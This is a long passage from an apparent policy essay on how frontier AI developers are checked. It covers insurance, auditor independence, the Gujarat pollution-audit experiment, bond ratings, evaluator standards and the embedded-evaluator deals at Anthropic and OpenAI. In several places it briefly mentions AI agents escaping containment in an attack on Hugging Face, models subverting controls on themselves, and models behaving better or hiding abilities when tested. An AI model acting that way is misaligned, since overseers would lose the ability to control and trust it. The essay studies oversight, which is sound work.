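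Weil also credits insurers with boiler inspection systems, which resemble the German association that began after the brewery explosion. Boilers are an easier case than AI because a boiler changes little between inspections, while a developer may release several new models in a year.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison because a single accident could cost more than any insurer has. According to CSIS, private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 brought in government support, and insurers formed pools to cover reactors. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. It has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover, so it doesn't have to worry about a rival profiting from its inspections. A monopolist might overcharge, but *Liability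 and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that the utilities' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, competes with American Nuclear Insurers for some business.

These insurers seem to have judged the risk well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that in the 1970s they expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. A government report had estimated one for every 20,000 years. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. Serious incidents have since become less than a tenth as common, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurers, because government inspectors were also at work.

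CSIS cautions that nuclear reactors are few, stay in known places and answer to one regulator. A fault in a widely used AI model, by contrast, could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Such losses are much harder to insure, but checking is less of a problem because only a few developers build these models.

### Did insurance make other industries safer?

Researchers disagree most about cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and reward companies for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that this never happened. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not that it does so properly. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved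 its security saved little or nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, because data on past harm is scarce and quickly goes out of date, and insurers competing for a new market will avoid expensive technical assessments.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and generally require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size discourages reckless expansion. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers can profit by charging enough overall, even if their clients have not become safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, though he did this research before joining. The questionnaires are a serious problem for Weil's plan, because cyber insurers had their own money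 at stake and still used cheap checks for years.

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, an effect called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of it in car insurance, but it also cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made pollution worse and at best helped slightly, while insurance against catastrophic leaks seems to have reduced harm. This is encouraging for AI, as long as insurers are willing to cover catastrophes.

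A liability insurer can also save money by making a client's carelessness harder to prove. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout would fix this by making developers liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody can prove they were careless. He cites the American laws of the 1910s that made employers clearly responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though other changes in industry may have contributed.

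### When the loss is larger than the insurer

An insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a developer's model causes $1 trillion in damage. The average loss is $1 billion a year, but an insurer with $20 billion in capital would bear only $20 million of it. A safety check costing $50 million that halved the chance would save society $500 million a year on average but the insurer only $10 million, so the insurer wouldn't buy it. If the policy paid at most $2 billion, the insurer would save only $1 million.

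Weil accepts this limit and says insurers are the right verifiers only for harms that private capital can cover. For larger harms, he suggests making every leading developer pay a share of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. The Price-Anderson Act similarly charges all reactor operators for an accident at one reactor. The table shows the effect if courts could collect up to $50 billion from each of five developers.

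| Who has to pay | Most they could pay | Average cost per year | Average saving per year if a check halves the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| The insurer and the developer at fault | $70 billion | $70 million | $35 million |
| The insurer and all five developers | $270 billion | $270 million | $135 million |
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |

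With shared liability, the $50 million check is worth buying for the developers as a group. But it saves each developer only $25 million, so the free-rider problem returns. Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. AI companies would insure one another through it and could buy checks together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper from AIUC, also proposes a mutual, along with catastrophe bonds to raise more capital from investors. A mutual may have less trouble with antitrust law than an ordinary pooled fund, because a federal statute exempts much of the insurance business. But it still couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

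A second remedy is a public backstop, in which the government pays part of the largest losses, as the US government does for terrorism. This would help victims but give the insurer no further reason to check. If taxpayers covered everything above $20 billion, the trillion-dollar disaster would still cost the insurer only $20 million a year on average. The government could charge developers for the backstop, and charge less to those that passed thorough checks. But officials would then have to judge the risk themselves, which Weil hoped to avoid.

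He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and have public officials monitor the most extreme risks. Disclosure would let other people use the insurer's work for free. It would be less useful for dangers the insurer had barely examined, since the insurer could honestly report that it had barely examined them.

Courts could also make developers take extreme risks into account by awarding damages after near misses. If a developer's practices had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, Weil would have a court award something like $1 billion even though the disaster never happened. The developer could afford to pay that, but the court would need a credible estimate of the probability.

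Weil argues that many precautions against ordinary losses also prevent catastrophes. The attack on Hugging Face involved weakened safeguards and a failure to contain OpenAI's agents, and both could contribute to a much worse incident. The argument is persuasive for security and monitoring, but less so for testing whether a model could help design a biological weapon, because that test may do little to reduce ordinary insurance claims.

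### What insurers sell in late 2026

Many insurers are preparing to avoid AI risks altogether. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, from the law firm Hunton, cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions that insurers had filed in 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

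Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and Hunton describes the rollout so far as limited. In October the insurance broker Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a step backward, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report. The same report cites an estimate by Aon, another broker, that more than 90% of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude them. An insurer that excludes AI damage has no reason to check for the risk of it, and one that covers it by accident may not know that it should check.

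A few insurers sell cover for AI, and some require a check first. AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system and certifies it before insuring it, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Another firm, Armilla, draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that insurers also ask for evaluation results and model cards. A model card is usually the developer's own description of its model, so an insurer that looks no further has not checked the safety claim. But a false answer on an application can give the insurer grounds to refuse to pay, so companies have some reason to be truthful.

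Insurers' coverage limits are too low to justify spending much on checks. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC and Munich Re cover up to $50 million. If a $50 million policy has a 2% yearly chance of paying out in full, a check that halves that chance saves the insurer an average of $500,000 a year. That is only $100,000 more than the $400,000 in credits that METR's investigators used on the Hugging Face attack, and the $400,000 doesn't include salaries.

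Even the largest developers have limited insurance. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

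Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurer owned by its only customer. A captive could satisfy a loosely written law, but the developer would be assessing its own risk and covering losses with its own money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends banning captives and requiring the leading developers to carry roughly $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes. Conversations with insurers reported in the paper suggest that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. They would probably refuse to provide much more than $500 million. Legislators would need to have a mutual in place, or make insurers form a joint pool, before developers could comply.

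## Does the choice of payer change what the checker reports?

Most of these plans include measures to stop a developer from choosing and paying its own verifier. Those measures are worthwhile only if a verifier the developer chose and paid would write a different report. If the report would be the same, the simplest way to fix the shortage of checks is a law that requires developers to buy them from any verifier they like. Otherwise, that law may produce many reports that give the public very little information.

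Nobody has tested this on AI. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which already had a law of this kind for factory pollution when economists persuaded the regulator to change the rules for half the factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court set up a scheme that required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured water and air pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. A factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity. The scheme also had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false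 reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

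The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010, with 233 under new rules and 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

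Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of factories under the old rules, whose auditors had not been warned that anyone would repeat their work. Those auditors had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit for dust from boilers, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract the least attention. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, covers all the pollutants.

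| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges repeated them | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, when auditors reported that a reading was within the limit, they were correct about two times in three at best. A regulator who ignored the audits and assumed every reading was within the limit would have been right 56% of the time, so the audits added little. Under the new rules, such reports were correct up to about nine times in ten. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed too many dust readings just below the limit.

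Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because an honest report of a minor violation rarely led to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

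The size of the improvement is less certain than the change in reporting, because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated improvement to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

### Which change made the auditors honest?

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show what each would have done alone. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and those same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the result.

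The higher fee is an unlikely explanation too. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per factory, but travelling there and measuring properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping the work. The higher fee made honest work more affordable but gave auditors no reason to do it, since they could have kept the money and invented the readings as before.

Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution had been falling at factories under the new rules, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The repeat measurements may also have helped. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors whose work had recently been repeated became more accurate even at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they suspected that the colleges might check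 their work there too.

The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or of payment from the pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, even with repeat measurements. If the fee came from a pool but factories chose who received it, they could still pick lenient auditors. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't support a fund that pays verifiers and lets developers choose them. It also doesn't test Miles Brundage's suggestion that the developer pay for the verifier but not choose it.

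### When borrowers began to pay for bond ratings

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these grades by subscription. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Between those years, both agencies graded the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

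*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fees were larger or the borrower was weaker. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out a change in the bonds themselves, which should have affected both agencies' ratings.

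Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, from about one rating in ten to about one in three between 1997 and 2007. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Issuers paid for ratings throughout this period, but they now had another agency to turn to. Competition may also have reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

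Both explanations point to a problem with plans to license many competing verifiers. More verifiers would lower prices and shorten queues, but if developers choose among them, reports may become more lenient as the market grows.

Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies that fit this pattern. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings of the same company when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams' ratings of packages of debt within a single agency, and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. Paying the fee from a different account may therefore do little if the people who write the report still depend on the client's goodwill.

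### Why accountants may be harder to sway

Listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, but some evidence suggests that this doesn't make the auditors more lenient. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied American companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so publicly, which the client doesn't want. Auditors who earned more from a client, whether for auditing or for other services, were no less likely to issue this warning. Reynolds and Francis (2001), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that the largest accounting firms were, if anything, stricter with the clients most important to their local offices.

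The usual explanation is that a large firm has more to lose from a scandal than from losing one client. Suppose an accounting firm has 1,000 clients and makes a profit of $1 million a year on each. Going easy on one client protects $1 million a year. If a scandal would drive away a tenth of the others, it would cost the firm about $100 million a year, so going easy loses money on average unless the chance of exposure is below about 1%. Investors can also sue an auditor who misled them.

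The argument that reputation keeps checkers honest is much weaker for a verifier of advanced AI, which might have only five clients. If each paid $1 million a year, a scandal that drove away the other four would lose the firm $4 million a year, so protecting one client would be profitable whenever the chance of exposure was below 25%.

The accounting studies are also limited because all the clients they compare were paying their auditors. If auditors were slightly too lenient with everyone, comparing large clients with small ones wouldn't reveal it. Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron also shows that people within a diversified firm can still depend heavily on one client. Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, but it was presumably a much larger share of the business the Houston partners brought in that year. The scandal destroyed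 Andersen, which gives other firms some reason to be careful, but the threat of such a scandal hadn't made the Houston office careful enough. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work best where there are few auditors, but they also conclude from recent American history that it isn't enough without oversight.

### Four ways to influence a verifier

The arguments about METR and Anthropic have mostly concerned money. A developer can also influence a verifier by deciding whether to hire it again, give it access to the next model, or offer its staff jobs. These pressures often occur together, so the evidence rarely separates their effects, but they need different remedies.

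Who chooses the verifier may matter more than who pays it. Fitch's growth gave issuers more choice of rating agency without changing who paid, and the quality of ratings fell. Stein and colleagues, summarizing the auditing literature, write that an auditor chosen by the company tends to be lenient so that it will be chosen again, while one appointed by a public body tries to earn reappointment through good work. They add that many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts of interest, for instance because they do consulting.

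A developer can use its control over access to influence even a verifier that refuses its money. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

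Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. These reasons are plausible, but a reader can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

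A developer can also shape the findings before the work begins by deciding how much access the evaluator gets. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that this access ends up determining the evaluator's whole method. An evaluator that hopes for more access next time has a reason to be tactful now, and the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard from some evaluators who are tactful for this reason.

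Job offers from developers tempt individual evaluators, who may care little about their organisation's fees. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and hopes for a job at a developer that pays $800,000. If a harsh report would cut her chance of an offer from 30% to 20%, it costs her $60,000 a year on average. Making her wait a year before taking the job would only reduce her five-year gain from $3 million to $2.4 million, so the offer would still be very attractive. The wait might matter more to the developer, which would have to reward a favour long after receiving it.

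| Arrangement | Who pays for the check | Who chooses the verifier | Who controls its next access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays, as in the White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Donations, as with METR | Donors, though developers supply free computing | The developer, by inviting it | The developer |
| Public body with powers like the EU AI Office's | Taxpayers | The public body | The public body, backed by fines |
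| Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The law guarantees access, but the developer can switch verifiers |
| Levy with random assignment | All covered developers | The fund or a government agency | The developer, unless the law compels it |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The developer, though the insurer can refuse cover |

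Only the public body takes all three decisions away from the developer, though a levy could do the same if the law also required the developer to give the checker access.

None of the six arrangements stops a developer from hiring the people who check it. That takes a separate rule, such as the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. California's legislators removed a 12-month waiting period from AB 1405. Such a rule would make it harder to find auditors in a field this small, because many of the people who know how to examine an advanced model learned by building one.

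### The evaluators' own standard

Verifiers have tried to address some of these pressures themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group that Bak-Coleman examined, published a standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR's staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), so the organisations that the standard governs helped to write it.

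Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for loopholes in the AEF-1 standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He wrote the article after people involved in the project responded to his first one by pointing him to AEF-1. He complains that the 19-page standard leaves out what other fields, especially medicine, have learned from their long experience with conflicts of interest.

Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman objects that a competitor could still have such control. His example is Goodfire. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. If Anthropic still holds its stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the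 public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion, but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI verifier could similarly keep staff with ties to a competing developer out of the final judgement, though this wouldn't help if an investor with such ties owned part of the verifier.

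The forum has since gone further for evaluators who work inside companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of 18 September, states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators. This covers competitors as well, so it closes much of the gap in section 2.2, though a minority investment like Anthropic's would presumably still be allowed. The letter also rules out any payment or other reward that depends on the findings, and says evaluators should keep full editorial control. Promising an evaluator a job in return for a favourable report would clearly break the rule on rewards, but an ordinary job offer that didn't mention the report probably wouldn't.

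Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts. Under 2.4(5), they must say whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. The word "simultaneously" is the clearest weakness Bak-Coleman identifies, because an evaluator who left the company last month or is negotiating to join it next month can truthfully answer "no". The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

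Bak-Coleman gives three real cases. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A METR contributor who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. METR itself disclosed the job talks in its assessment's disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source, although it answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

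That case also suggests that the forum might defend itself by pointing to Section 2.4, which begins with a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. Job talks are plainly relevant, so the checklist may be narrower than the standard. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question would reveal them. But evaluators in a hurry are likely to answer just the questions they are asked, and the forum could fix this by adding one line about the past four years and any current job talks. He published the article on 3 December 2026, so the forum has had very little time to respond.

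Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about family ties. In his invented example, an evaluator has given his shares in the developer to his sister, who still works there, and no question on the checklist would reveal it. He also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, which could be fixed by publishing those stakes. His last objection is that the standard can't deal with the hope of future access. A code that verifiers write for themselves can't solve this problem, because developers decide whom to invite back.

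### Pollution, bonds and AI

Gujarat's auditors measured chemicals in water, and an engineer with the same equipment could repeat the measurement ten days later. A second team can likewise rerun an AI test that uses a standard set of questions. Repeating a fifth of the questions adds about 20% to the cost of the test if each costs as much as it did the first time. Random repeats and a bonus for accuracy could work well for tests like this.

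Judgements are harder to repeat. NDTV reported that METR's staff disagreed about Anthropic's pace, and two honest teams could disagree at least as much about whether a model is hiding its abilities. If a fund paid verifiers for agreeing with a second team, they might only learn to guess what that team would say.

Bond ratings are a closer match to AI safety checks, because they are also judgements by a few specialised firms that want repeat business from large clients. But bonds default often enough for researchers to discover within a few years that an agency has become too generous. Serious AI disasters are much rarer, so a lenient verifier could keep its reputation for longer than a lenient rating agency. This makes the evidence from bonds more worrying for AI, because ratings became less reliable even though investors could eventually compare them with defaults.

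AI verifiers have some advantages over Gujarat's auditors. They publish many of their reports, rivals and journalists read those reports closely, and many of their staff joined out of concern about the technology. Gujarat's audits went to a regulator that hardly looked at them. These differences probably make AI verifiers unlikely to fabricate results, but do less to stop them from softening a summary, asking a narrow question, or deciding not to push for another week of testing.

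The evidence is strong enough to count against a mandate that lets developers choose their verifiers and has nobody repeat the work. Gujarat had such a mandate for more than a decade, and its audits were still badly wrong despite certificates, limits on how long an auditor could stay and the threat of being struck off. The same evidence counts much less against developer funding itself. Drug companies pay most of the cost of the FDA's reviews of their products but can't pick the reviewer, and the complaint there has been about deadlines.

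In Gujarat, the price of an audit had fallen below the cost of doing it, a warning sign that would be easy to watch for in AI. A regulator could compare the fee, days of access and computing power behind each published check with what the work normally takes. The four business days that SecureBio got with OpenAI's Astra would have stood out, whoever was paying.

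## Is money the real shortage, or access and staff?

More money would not have given SecureBio a fifth day with Astra, because OpenAI controlled access to the model. A bigger budget produces more checks only if verifiers can find people to do the work and developers give those people access. Plans for paying verifiers mostly assume that more money is enough.

### The scarcest input sets the total

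Suppose each check needs $1 million, a trained team and a developer's permission. In one year there is money for 20 checks, staff for 8 and access for 5. The number of checks that verifiers can complete is the smallest of the three:

min(20, 8, 5) = 5

| Change | Money for | Staff for | Access for | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Twice the money | 40 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
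| Twice the staff | 20 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Twice the access | 20 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Twice the staff and access | 20 | 16 | 10 | 10 |

In the five-party example, parties that decided separately paid for 40% of the best total. If they did that here, there would be money for 8 checks instead of 20, but verifiers would still complete 5. Free riding would reduce funding without reducing the number of completed checks, and a levy that ended it would add no checks until verifiers got more access.

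In practice, money, staff and access are not fully separate. Money can increase staff if higher pay attracts people or grants train them, though training takes years. A verifier with poor access can still carry out a check and reach a weaker conclusion, so a shortage of access may make some checks shallow and prevent others.

### Too few people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full-time, which suggests that staff are scarce. METR's experience suggests this too. Donors have promised it several times what it spent in 2024, but it still gave limited capacity as its reason for not publishing time horizons for three leading models. Hiring and training take time, so the gap between its funding and its capacity may narrow.

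METR could probably afford to pay more. Doubling every salary in 2024 would have cost it about $4.1 million. But if METR hires from another verifier, the field completes no more checks. Higher pay increases the total only if it attracts people from outside the field, and many people with the right skills work for developers.

Raising pay to attract more teams gets expensive quickly. Suppose eight teams cost $1 million each, and two more would leave developers for $1.5 million each. If the existing teams expect the same pay, the total rises from $8 million to $15 million, so each extra team effectively costs $3.5 million.

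Secrecy worsens the shortage of evaluators. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what those six are doing. This protects Anthropic's information, but it stops the six from handing work to colleagues outside the group when they fall behind. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols, which further shrink the pool of evaluators.

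Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. If five developers each took in a team of six, they would need 30 people, about a tenth of a field of 300. With teams of 20, they would need 100 people, a third of the field.

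Verifiers already use AI to read what they can't read themselves, with mixed results. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and found that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Better models should help, but if a verifier uses a developer's model to look for faults in that developer's models, the model doing the checking may have the same faults.

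### What a verifier can do without an invitation

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments of particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them. It did the other three without any company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models' weights. The list doesn't prove that METR needed the developers' cooperation for the other 12, because it could have bought ordinary access to those models once they were on sale. But a customer can't test a model before its release, and usually can't read its full chain of thought.

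Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons for looking beyond the finished model. Some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to Apollo, the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much too early in development for tests of final versions to have caught it.

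Apollo sells expertise in this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the point about internal use is hard to dispute, because an outsider can't examine a model whose existence the developer hasn't announced. OpenAI had given outsiders some early access before 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates.

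### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

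Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the arrangement's three tiers. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only group in it.

METR's six staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for other companies, though according to Clubic, Anthropic will generally try to share them when there is a good enough reason.

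Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are much better than those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's staff had to approve the text.

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was understaffed, was too close socially to Anthropic's employees, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The ban on vetoes addresses part of this criticism, but Anthropic can still legally decline to invite METR back. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, which is the main reason Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision makes its own scheme look stronger than it is.

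### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that OpenAI too would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The questions are whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning.

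METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work. The main audience for that work is OpenAI's own staff.

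Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually frank about the terms and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
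| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four questions about subversion | OpenAI's own tests of alignment |
| Duration | Eight weeks in the agreement announced in September | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended in 2027 |
| Contact with staff | Open, apart from a few subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI provides |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports, but claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on models used only internally |
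| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The difference in scope matters more than the difference in length. METR can examine whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, while thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors has been asked to examine whether OpenAI follows its own. A narrow scope also makes a favourable result easier to misread. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests are good, that wouldn't show that OpenAI acts on the results.

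Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal that decision to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. OpenAI can end any of these pilots by letting it expire.

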